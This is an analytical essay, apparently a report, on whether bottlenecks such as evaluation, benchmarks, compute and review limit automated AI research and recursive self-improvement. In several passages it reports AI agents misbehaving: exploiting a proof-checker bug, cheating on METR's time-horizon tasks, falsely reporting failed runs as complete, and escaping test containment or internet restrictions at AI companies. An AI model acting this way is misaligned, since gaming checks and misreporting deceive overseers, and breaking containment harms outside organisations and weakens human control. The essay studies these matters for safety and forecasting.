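Chen and colleagues call the link between signals and gains a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Part of this link may be unavoidable, because without a reliable check nobody can demonstrate an improvement, even a real one. The survey also covers only published papers, which reveal little about the most advanced work inside AI companies.

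### The Evaluation Problem

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by fourteen researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, describes a more general version of this difficulty. It considers how AI might advance from human level to well beyond the ability of large organisations, and lists seven possible bottlenecks, including one it calls the Evaluation Problem. Developers would need feedback that grows as fast as the systems improve, measures general intelligence, gives frequent numerical scores and still works above human level. Nobody knows how to produce such feedback, and the researchers warn that self-improvement may stall or degenerate without it.

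One reason they give is that systems under strong pressure to raise a score soon reach the top of a fixed benchmark or find flaws in how it works. Automatic graders are especially vulnerable because their designers prepare them for the behaviour they expect, and a large group of agents may find behaviour that nobody expected. The other is that, above human level, people have no solutions of their own to compare with the system's and cannot review its work quickly enough.

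Even formal proof checking can fail if the software that does it has a bug. In a case study that Genewein and colleagues cite, a group of AI agents worked on mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One found a bug in the proof checker, and others began to exploit it. Some agents protested and tried to alert the organisers. The DeepMind report treats this response as a sign that AI systems could help police one another.

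Genewein and colleagues see two ways forward. AI systems could write new tests automatically, for example by setting problems for one another, but it is unclear how to turn this into a practical measure of general intelligence. Developers could instead give systems an open-ended goal, such as making scientific progress, but success at such a goal is rare, so feedback would be slow and noisy. They leave open whether the problem will slow AI progress or halt it for years.

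A software intelligence explosion would not need a complete solution, because the company only has to know whether its systems are getting better at improving algorithms. Training times and test losses partly measure this. The Evaluation Problem is therefore a better argument for lopsided progress, like the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues expect, than for no acceleration. It would matter more if improving algorithms also required judgement that no automatic score captures.

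### Two unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of judgement by giving agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not find the answers online. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

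One question was whether developers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build a warning system that detects when a model for tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had $3,000 to spend on using the model, a separate budget for chips and full web access. It had five days, which the organisers extended to six.

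The agents handled the engineering well. They searched the literature, repaired faults in rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in to fix the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing, but did not help with the research itself. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original authors found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

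Both authors nevertheless rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewer of the personality paper said that the traits were hand-picked, the training data was poorly justified and the experiments were hard to understand. In the other paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both papers were also hard to read and exceeded the page limit.

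The agents had gone wrong early. The one working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five. Both had abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after tests too small to show whether those aims were achievable. Neither spent half of its $3,000 budget, so more money would probably not have saved the papers.

The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. In fifteen rounds, that copy never recommended acceptance, and it named many of the faults that the human experts later found. But it listed the serious faults among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed to redesign the experiments or start again.

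An AI system may therefore learn to recognise poor research before it can do good research. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI judge could drive rapid progress, because developers could train research agents on its verdicts. The researchers could not tell whether they had found such a judge, because both papers were bad and a judge that rejected everything would have done equally well.

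Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had to submit a paper and could not simply report that they had failed. Several organisers had publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement was near, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design and their reading of the results. They also accept that companies may be able to speed up AI research without automating research on open-ended questions like these.

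The objection that a better model or better software for running it might have changed the outcome is weaker, because a second attempt at the tables question, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, failed in much the same way. That agent used realistic data, an improvement on the first attempt, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left to test its best idea properly.

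A larger test also found that agents fall short when a scientist supplies the direction. In *Into the Unknown* (Kim and colleagues, 2026), agents had to write follow-ups to 15 recent papers in the computational and physical sciences, in directions supplied by the original authors. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports the results for nine agents, which produced 135 papers in total. An AI judge found that 21 met every criterion for research integrity, such as whether the reported numbers matched the recorded results. None of those 21 also met every criterion for completeness and scientific quality. The standard was strict, because a paper that failed one criterion failed the whole category.

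### Research taste

In the NeurIPS test, the agents' initial ideas were reasonable. They failed later, when they had to decide what would count as a good answer and whether a disappointing result meant the idea was wrong or the test was too weak. Research taste includes these decisions as well as the initial choice of question.

Chen and colleagues divide choosing research directions into two tasks. The first is judging a direction that somebody has proposed. The second is thinking of directions and noticing when a question is no longer worth answering. Anthropic also describes choosing research directions as a remaining weakness of its models.

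Researchers have begun to test AI models on the first task. SoundnessBench, a benchmark in the survey, contains 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, with human reviewers' soundness scores for each. Twelve leading models tended to be too optimistic about the proposals. But AI systems did better than human experts in some of the cases that Chan and colleagues reviewed, so performance seems to depend heavily on the kind of judgement required.

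*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares models' proposals with the research that people published that year. It also has human reviewers judge whether the proposals that match no published work are weak or merely untried. Both checks are needed because a model could copy the research community's habits without distinguishing good ones from bad.

People also find it hard to judge ideas in advance. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), reviewers in an earlier experiment rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than researchers' ideas, though less feasible. When experts carried out both sets of ideas, the model's ideas lost their advantage in novelty and reviewers preferred the finished human projects. An AI system trained on the first ratings would have learned to overrate the model's ideas. Getting the better ratings required carrying out the projects, so good training data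 for research taste is slow and expensive to collect.

The second task has no benchmark. A system could pass every check and still work for months on a question that no longer matters. Chen and colleagues suggest deliberately giving systems outdated goals and recording whether the systems detect the problem.

A company could leave the choice of research directions to people, since choosing a direction takes far less labour than pursuing it. But by Amdahl's law, as agents became much faster, the time people took to choose would eventually limit the pace of research.

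### Faults in the benchmarks

Benchmarks avoid the need for an expert to read every result, but they can contain serious errors. SWE-bench Pro tests whether models can add features to real software projects. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended it as a replacement for the older SWE-bench Verified, whose answers had leaked into training data. By July, OpenAI had found that SWE-bench Pro was also unreliable, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken.

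OpenAI used an automatic filter to pick out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken. Five experienced engineers also reviewed each task, which gave a count of 249. Some tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions because of details the instructions never mentioned. Others had vague or misleading instructions, or tests so lax that unfinished work could pass. A separate audit of the whole set, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%.

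The best models' score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%, so at least 10 points of the top score must come from broken tasks. On the engineers' figures, at least 14 points came from broken tasks, but lax tests were the main fault in only 9.4% of tasks. Lax tests therefore explain only some of these passes. In the remaining cases, models may have guessed details missing from the instructions or remembered the original code.

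A benchmark with broken tasks can still rank two models correctly if both fail the same ones. It becomes much less useful once models solve most of the sound tasks, because differences in their scores then come increasingly from the broken ones. A company that kept choosing the higher-scoring model then might be selecting for good guesses or memorized answers.

The length of tasks that a model can complete is also hard to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at a 50% success rate. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The estimate depended mostly on how METR scored those attempts:

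| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, which represents more than a year of progress at the doubling time of about three months that Chan and colleagues give. METR considers none of the three figures robust, so it relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research. People could turn to other evidence because they recognised that the measurement had failed, and an automated loop would also need to recognise such failures.

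### AI reviewers

The most obvious shortcut is to have AI systems review the research, which is cheap and fast. In one well-known test of chatbot answers that Chen and colleagues describe, AI judges agreed with people about 80% of the time. Judging research is harder. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two models each reviewed five agent-written papers twice. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave them an average of 5.4 out of 10 and considered all five good enough for a conference workshop. Muse Wonder gave them an average of 4.1 and rejected some of them. The two models agreed more on specific criteria, rating the papers fairly high for correctness and low for clarity and for how widely the findings applied.

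AI reviewers do better when they can inspect the underlying work. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which automated reviewers who saw only the manuscripts rated the best agent's papers as highly as an average human submission to a major conference. Reviewers who could also check the code and results found those ratings too generous. The agents' own reports are an especially poor substitute for these checks. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes another study, in which 641 of 849 failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete.

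Several reviewers can be much better than one if they make different mistakes. In the example at the start of this section, 9 real improvements and 99 useless or harmful changes passed the company's test. A second, independent test with the same accuracy would leave about 8 real improvements and 10 other changes, and a third would leave about 7 and 1. The share of passing changes that were real improvements would rise from 8% to 45% and then to 88%. But if all three tests relied on the same model and it made the same mistakes each time, the second and third would remove nothing.

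People can also write the criteria once and let AI systems apply them many times. *Into the Unknown* uses this method. The original authors set the criteria for 15 projects, and according to *Beyond fabrication*, the AI judge then graded 135 papers four times each. This saves experts a lot of time and leaves the hardest judgement to people. The method works less well when research produces something valuable that nobody anticipated when writing the criteria.

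### Cheap scores and final checks

A company can also replace a slow, expensive measure with a quick score that usually moves with it, such as the result of a small training run. The danger is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure can become less reliable when people optimize for it. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained a model against a learned judge. As they trained it harder, the model's true quality first rose with the judge's score, then peaked and fell.

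An AI system may be able to detect when a score has become misleading. In an experiment from the survey, a system spent several weeks improving a 30-billion-parameter model with no human involvement. It came eighth out of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry. Partway through, its internal score kept reaching new highs while its results on an outside measure stayed the same. The system detected this and changed how it searched. People had still chosen the goal and supplied the outside measure, which the system needed to detect the problem.

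The third shortcut is to make many cheap attempts and check only the best ones carefully. Suppose a company tries 100 changes that have no effect, and its benchmark has random error with a standard deviation of one point. The best change will appear to improve the score by about 2.5 points. If the company retests the top five on fresh tasks, which adds only 5% more testing, the apparent gains will mostly vanish. The final check has to be separate from the score that selected the candidates, or it will repeat the same error.

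When experts make the final check, their time soon becomes the limit. Kirgis and colleagues say that reviewing an agent's paper in depth takes days. If a review takes two days and an agent writes a paper every six, one full-time reviewer can keep up with three agents. An AI reviewer that safely discarded nine papers in ten would raise that to 30 agents, which is still far from enough for millions of automated researchers.

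The most convincing final check on changes to a model is a large training run. It takes months and tests many changes together, so the company can't tell from a disappointing result which change was at fault. It can train further versions with some changes left out, but that uses the same scarce chips as its other experiments. Poor early checks therefore worsen the shortage of computing power.

### Human research has imperfect signals too

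An optimist can reply that AI research has advanced quickly even though human scientists have never had a perfect way to judge research. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS tested its review process by having two committees assess the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

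Simple arithmetic supports this reply. Suppose a company considers 100 changes, half of which would each help by one unit and half of which would each do one unit of harm. With a perfect test, it would adopt all 50 good changes and no bad ones, for a gain of 50. If the test is right only 70% of the time, the company adopts 35 good changes and 15 bad ones, for a gain of 20. If it runs the test five times and follows the majority, and the errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time and the gain rises to about 34. Random error therefore slows progress but doesn't cap it, and a company can reduce the error by spending more on testing.

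Bias is more dangerous than random error because repeating a judgment doesn't remove it. Learned judges, for example, tend to favour longer answers and answers like their own. Human reviewers are biased too, but they differ from one another more than copies of one model do. Other researchers also find mistakes when they try to build on published work, though this can take years. A loop that produced a year's research in a month would need to find its mistakes twelve times as fast to keep the same safeguard.

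An AI company can test its research in a way that many sciences can't, by seeing whether its next model is better at real work. This keeps a bad internal score from misleading it forever. But the more research it does between large training runs, the further it can go wrong before finding out, and automation would increase the amount of research between runs unless the runs also became shorter.

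## Whether a company seeking profit would find the shortcuts

Small experiments, generated training data and AI reviewers all work less well than the slow methods they replace, but they cost much less. Each is a possible 80/20 shortcut, an imperfect workaround that removes most of a bottleneck for a small part of the effort of a full solution. AI companies have a lot of money at stake in finding such shortcuts. If they usually succeed, a bottleneck that seems strict in theory may be fairly weak inside a company.

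### The argument for shortcuts

The argument runs as follows:

1. A bottleneck has a price. While researchers wait for an experiment, the company goes without the better model that the result might lead to.
2. The company gains by lowering that price. It gains more as the rest of the work gets faster, because the slow step then takes up more of the total time.
3. Most of the gain needs only an imperfect fix. The company can shorten the slow step, or skip it in most cases, without removing it.
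4. Bottlenecks will therefore be weaker in practice than in theory. Theories tend to assume that people keep working in the same way, but companies can change how they work.

In the invented 100-day research cycle used earlier to explain Amdahl's law, shortening the wait for experiments becomes more valuable as AI speeds up the other work. Suppose the company spends $10 billion a year on research. At first, cutting the 30-day wait by one day makes research about 1% faster, which is worth about $100 million a year at that level of spending. Once AI systems have cut the other work from 70 days to 3.5, cutting a day from the wait makes research about 3% faster, which is worth about $300 million a year.

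A shortcut that costs $200 million a year for each day it saves would be a bargain after automation, even if it was a waste of money before. Abundant AI labour would also make it cheaper to search for shortcuts. This helps to answer the objection that AI companies have had plenty of money for years, so they have presumably found the easy shortcuts already and the remaining bottlenecks are hard to work around.

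Nobody appears to have published the whole argument, but parts of it are familiar. Tom Davidson applied it to data when he told Transformer that "The market economy will find a way." Ryan Greenblatt suggested in an online debate that AI systems could make the labour in AI research ten times as productive by doing fairly banal things extremely fast and cheaply. He mostly meant engineering, including work that makes experiments easier to run and less wasteful of chips. He estimated that running 50 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, for a quarter of the time each would have cost about $400,000 a year, comparable to one researcher's salary. His opponent thought cheap engineering might double the productivity of research labour but not raise it tenfold, because senior researchers would still have to decide which ideas deserved a large experiment.

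The idea of moving resources comes from another online exchange. One participant pointed out that if a company makes its tightest bottleneck four times as wide, it speeds up only until the next-tightest bottleneck limits it. Another replied that the company would presumably move resources to the new bottleneck, but wondered whether human organisations could react fast enough.

### What an imperfect fix is worth

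Suppose the invented company's engineers find a smaller test that takes 6 days instead of 30. The table shows what happens if the test is always right, and if it is sometimes wrong and the company also has to run the full 30-day experiment.

| The 30-day wait | Average wait | Whole cycle | Speed-up over the original 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shortcut | 30 days | 33.5 days | 3.0 times |
| Shortcut is always right | 6 days | 9.5 days | 10.5 times |
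| Shortcut is wrong one time in five, and the company notices | 12 days | 15.5 days | 6.5 times |
| Shortcut is wrong half the time, and the company notices | 21 days | 24.5 days | 4.1 times |
| Company can't tell which results are wrong, so it always runs the full experiment too | 36 days | 39.5 days | 2.5 times |
| No wait at all | 0 days | 3.5 days | 28.6 times |

Even an unreliable shortcut can be worth using. If it gives a wrong answer one time in five, research still goes more than twice as fast as it would without the shortcut, and the company saves time as long as the shortcut fails less than four times in five. But this is true only if the company notices the failures. A company that can't tell good results from bad must either repeat every test in full, which takes longer than never using the shortcut, or accept the bad results and build on them.

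The name "80/20" also makes the fix sound slightly better than it is. The shortcut that is always right removes 80% of the waiting but brings less than a third of the extra speed that would come from removing all of it, because the remaining 6 days of waiting are still most of the cycle when the other work takes only 3.5 days. One good shortcut can satisfy someone who expects automation to make research five or ten times as fast, but a 25-fold speedup requires almost eliminating the wait.

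By Amdahl's law, the shortcut raises the maximum speed-up from 3.3 times to about 17, or to about 8 if one answer in five is wrong. A second shortcut of the same quality would raise it again. But each new shortcut applies to a smaller remaining part of the original problem, so the argument, like the one for saving chips, supports a large one-off speed-up better than a runaway one.

### How quickly a company adapts

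The most detailed record of a company adapting to AI comes from ordinary software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the developers to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues review before the company adopts them. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools, so He and colleagues regard the results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

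Output did not reach 2.09 times its early-2025 level until the tenth month. The announcement itself had little effect. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used the tools, then kept growing with use, to about 1.5 times the earlier level after three months and 2 times after nine. Some of the rise may have had other causes. In their main estimate, which allows for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues put output at 1.46 times its earlier level. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant, though these methods probably understate an effect that grows with use.

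The developers do not seem to have gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and working extra days explains at most a fifth of the gain. But the company's spending on one of the tools, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and the tool's cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

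As coding sped up, review became the bottleneck. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. It responded with something very like an 80/20 shortcut:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
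| A review by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

The shortcut seems to have worked so far. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. He and his colleagues warn that these measures would miss hidden defects and code that has become hard to maintain.

This company behaved much as the argument predicts. It met a new bottleneck, found a cheap but imperfect way around it, and kept going. The process took ten months, in which an AI company could train about three generations of models. People spent much of that time learning to use the tools, which automated researchers would not need to do. Old systems were another obstacle. Output rose by 44% in code collections that the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. AI companies have newer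 code than most firms, so old systems may hinder them less.

AI review has not removed the problem elsewhere, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which combines interviews with a survey of developers. Almost all respondents had some experience of AI review, and 79% used AI to understand the changes they were reviewing. But only 13–23% had it write review comments without a person involved, and 89% checked whether AI comments on the changes they reviewed were valid. Developers seem to have turned to AI review because they had more changes to review, and those who used it still struggled with the volume.

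Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a wider gap between effort and results. They estimate that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Amdahl's law would give these two figures if coding made up a little over a third of the work behind a release and nothing else got faster. Some of the extra coding may also have been wasted. Either way, the prospect of profit had not yet led these developers to remove whatever kept releases from rising as much as coding.

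He and colleagues mention an older example of such a delay. Companies invested heavily in information technology from the 1970s to the 1990s, but the technology raised productivity only where they also reorganised their work, trained workers in new skills and let more of them make decisions. Competition rewarded the firms that found these shortcuts, but finding them took years. This suggests that bottlenecks would delay the automation of AI research more than limit how far it goes. The length of the delay depends on how much of the reorganising the AI systems can do themselves.

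### Whether profit points at research

A company may also have better uses for its money than speeding up research, as Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025). Between 1988 and 2022, private research added only about 0.2 percentage points a year to American productivity growth, and public research added about the same. Together they accounted for about a fifth of labour productivity growth. Even if research caused all of the growth that extra labour and equipment don't explain, a 1% rise in research spending would increase output only half as much as a 1% rise in labour.

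The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so the market for automating ordinary jobs is far larger. A firm that makes a discovery also captures only part of its value, because other firms benefit too. Erdil and Barnett therefore expected AI companies to earn more from systems that browse the web, use office software and do standard white-collar work than from systems that assist leading scientists.

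Erdil and Barnett doubted that research would be automated first. Of 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job, they judged that only six needed reasoning alone, and that the others required laboratory work, long projects or coordination with other people. They argued that by the time AI systems could do everything a researcher does, those systems would be able to do most other jobs as well.

This last point applies less well to AI research, which needs no wet laboratory. Critics of the article gave further reasons to expect AI companies to automate their own research early. AI researchers are very well paid, so replacing them makes sense even while AI labour is expensive. Few regulations require a person to do the work. The companies understand it better than any other job and own detailed records of it. Failures also matter less in research than in surgery, since a few excellent results can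 make up for many bad ones. Governments might also push for this automation, because a lead in AI, chips or weapons could matter more to them than a larger economy.

National growth figures are a poor guide to what an AI company should do. A company that finds a better training method can use it to improve the product it sells, and can keep the method secret for a while. Other companies still get some of the value. Transformer reports that Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of illicitly training their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models, and that smaller companies can in effect multiply their computing power several times this way. Copying is a shortcut that gives the copier most of the benefit for a small part of the work, but it reduces what the leading company can earn from research, and it only works while somebody else does the research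 in full.

How companies divide their chips is more direct evidence of where they expect to profit. Anthropic had to disclose part of its own split in October 2026, when it published its S-1, the filing American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. The figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which estimated the rows for free access and research.

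| Anthropic's finances | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion (44% of compute) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

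In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned almost $7 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing to serve customers, and it reported that customers wanted more than it could supply. Yet it put about two and a half times as much computing into research, training and internal use. A company that cared only about that year's profit would have used more of its chips to serve customers. Anthropic evidently expects research to be more profitable in the long run, or fears the consequences of falling behind.

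Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), similarly concludes from the filing that "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. A prospectus is meant to attract investors, so Anthropic may exaggerate the plan's chances of success, but the filing is good evidence of what the company wants to do.

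The spending figures are less conclusive about automated research in particular. The largest category includes both training models for office work and experiments on better algorithms, and Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that much of the company's revenue growth has come from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work. This fits Erdil and Barnett's view of where the revenue would come from, but a company can earn its revenue from ordinary work and still use most of its chips for research. In coding, serving customers and automating research hardly compete, because a model that writes better software for customers also does so for the company's researchers.

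Anthropic's compute bills could change how it divides chips between research and paying customers. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company also intends to set up its own data centres, while Tom's Hardware puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. The five largest deals alone would cost about $103 billion a year once the chips arrive, more than twice the company's annualised revenue in the second quarter of 2026. More chips would ease the bottleneck in research, but if revenue grew more slowly than planned, the company would come under pressure to use them for paying customers.

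### When a shortcut costs more than it saves

Shortcuts can also cause damage that does not show up in the research budget. In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to contain them, and both companies then chose to slow down.

For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In September, the company announced a broader pause after an agent in training got round restrictions on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. This pause covered other training, testing and use of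 software tools by the company's most capable models. OpenAI then shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Simulated environments are one of the main ways to get round a shortage of human data, so the company gave up part of a working shortcut because of the risk. A shortage of chips, data or ideas was not what limited the pace of work at either company in those weeks.

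Pauses matter more as research gets faster. Suppose each year of research at the old pace leads to one incident and one two-week pause, so the year's work takes 54 weeks. If automation makes the research ten times as fast, the same work takes 5.2 weeks plus the two-week pause, and the overall speed-up is 7.5 times. At a hundred times the research speed, it is about 21 times, and it can never exceed 27. The company could raise that limit by spending more on security, which would make incidents rarer and pauses shorter, or by no longer pausing.

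Competition makes the second option tempting. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Mowshowitz takes the S-1 to confirm that Anthropic will not slow down alone, since the company believes the other measures need the whole industry. A pause by one company is therefore likely to be short, because each week gives its rivals time to catch up, while a pause that binds every company could last much longer, and no company could get out of it by spending money.

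The 2026 pauses are good evidence that companies will sometimes give up speed, even with a lot of money at stake, but weaker evidence about what would happen in an accelerating loop. OpenAI lost about two weeks of ordinary progress by pausing for two weeks. A company whose research ran ten times as fast would lose the equivalent of 20 weeks in the same time.

### What money can and cannot reduce

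*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay in the newsletter Technologik, rejects the idea that capable systems can work around most obstacles. It calls the bottlenecks "structural, not incidental", meaning they will not disappear just because companies develop models faster. The evidence supports the essay on some bottlenecks and Davidson on others.

AI companies' response to the limited supply of good internet text supports Davidson's view. As Forethought notes, the shortage was a reason to expect AI progress to slow in 2025, but new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. Transformer reports that AI companies' spending on outside data also rose to billions of dollars a year within two years. Companies have also found many small ways to use computing more efficiently. Hyperdimensional reports Amodei's estimate that many kinds of changes let each leading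 company get about four times as much from the same chips every year.

Self-driving cars are the best counterexample. Several rich companies pursued them because the potential profit was enormous, but the work has taken decades. Transformer cites a case study in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare the development of self-driving cars with that of AlphaZero, which mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars followed a similar path, but safety and practical constraints limited how much they could learn from each round of testing. Companies could buy more cars, but a mistake on a public road would still do more harm than a lost game of chess.

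Most AI research is closer to the chess program than to the car, because a failed experiment harms nobody and the company can run another. It becomes more like the car when a test needs a full-size model, a real customer or an internet connection. Known workarounds show that companies often get around a bottleneck, but not how often they fail, because a shortage that nobody solves soon looks like a natural feature of the field. People remember the shortage of internet text, by contrast, as a problem that the industry solved.

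The table sorts the bottlenecks by what a rich company could do about each within about a year.

| Bottleneck | What money can reduce | What money cannot reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Most of the human labour in writing and repairing code | The need to decide what is worth building |
| Review of routine work | Most of the reading that people do now | Faults that appear only after months of use |
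| Chips | Waste in experiments, and competition from other uses of the same chips | The construction time of data centres that nobody has started |
| Training time | The length of each run, at some cost in quality | The need to take training steps in order |
| Data | Shortages that experts or simulations can fill | The wait for the results of long projects |
| Research directions | The cost of trying several at once | The time it takes to learn which one was right |
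| Safety and public trust | The number of incidents, through better security and testing | A ban or a pause that other people impose |

Money works best on bottlenecks of labour or habit, since AI systems can supply the labour and a company can change its own habits. It works badly when the company has to wait for events that must happen in sequence or needs someone else's consent. Data owned by other firms is a mixed case. Forethought thinks an AI company could offer such a firm more than the firm's expected future profits, perhaps in the AI company's shares, because the data would be worth more to the buyer than to the seller. But some owners will refuse because they want to run their own business, employees may resist helping to train their replacements, and the law may delay some uses of customers' data. AI companies also usually court business customers today by promising never to train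 on their data.

A cap that a sceptic calculates from today's methods is therefore probably too low, often by several times, wherever the slow step is mainly labour or waste. The adjustment should be much smaller for large training runs and long-term research choices, where a shortcut is hardest to check. There is no public account of how far Anthropic has already worked around its own bottlenecks. METR examined the question in its November 2026 assessment, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

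## What has been observed inside AI companies

The most detailed evidence from inside an AI company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether its models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI. They concluded that the pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, and they saw no bottleneck that would stop progress within a year. They were very uncertain about the doubling and said they had no confidence in their view of the bottlenecks.

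### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, the computing power used in training, staff numbers, code output, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. They held about 15 interviews with key staff and met often with two Anthropic researchers who, METR believes, know more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration.

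METR's interviews did not cover particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a few pieces of information. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

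METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. The timing may have biased Anthropic, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, as Chan and Huamani of the Associated Press report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A company that tells investors it must automate its own research has some reason to welcome a finding that this research is speeding up. But Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish says the work with METR began earlier in the year, and the finding was also awkward for a company whose chief executive had just asked the industry to slow down.

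### How firm the doubling is

METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. Other ways of analysing the scores give different answers:

| Analysis | Rate of progress since October 2025, compared with before |
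|---|---|
| Anthropic's own estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times |
| METR's main estimate, which adds newer unreleased models | 1.9 times |
| METR's estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Lowest and highest of METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 and 2.9 times |

Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored too low, which would mean some of the apparent speed-up is not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case including the competitors distorts the comparison.

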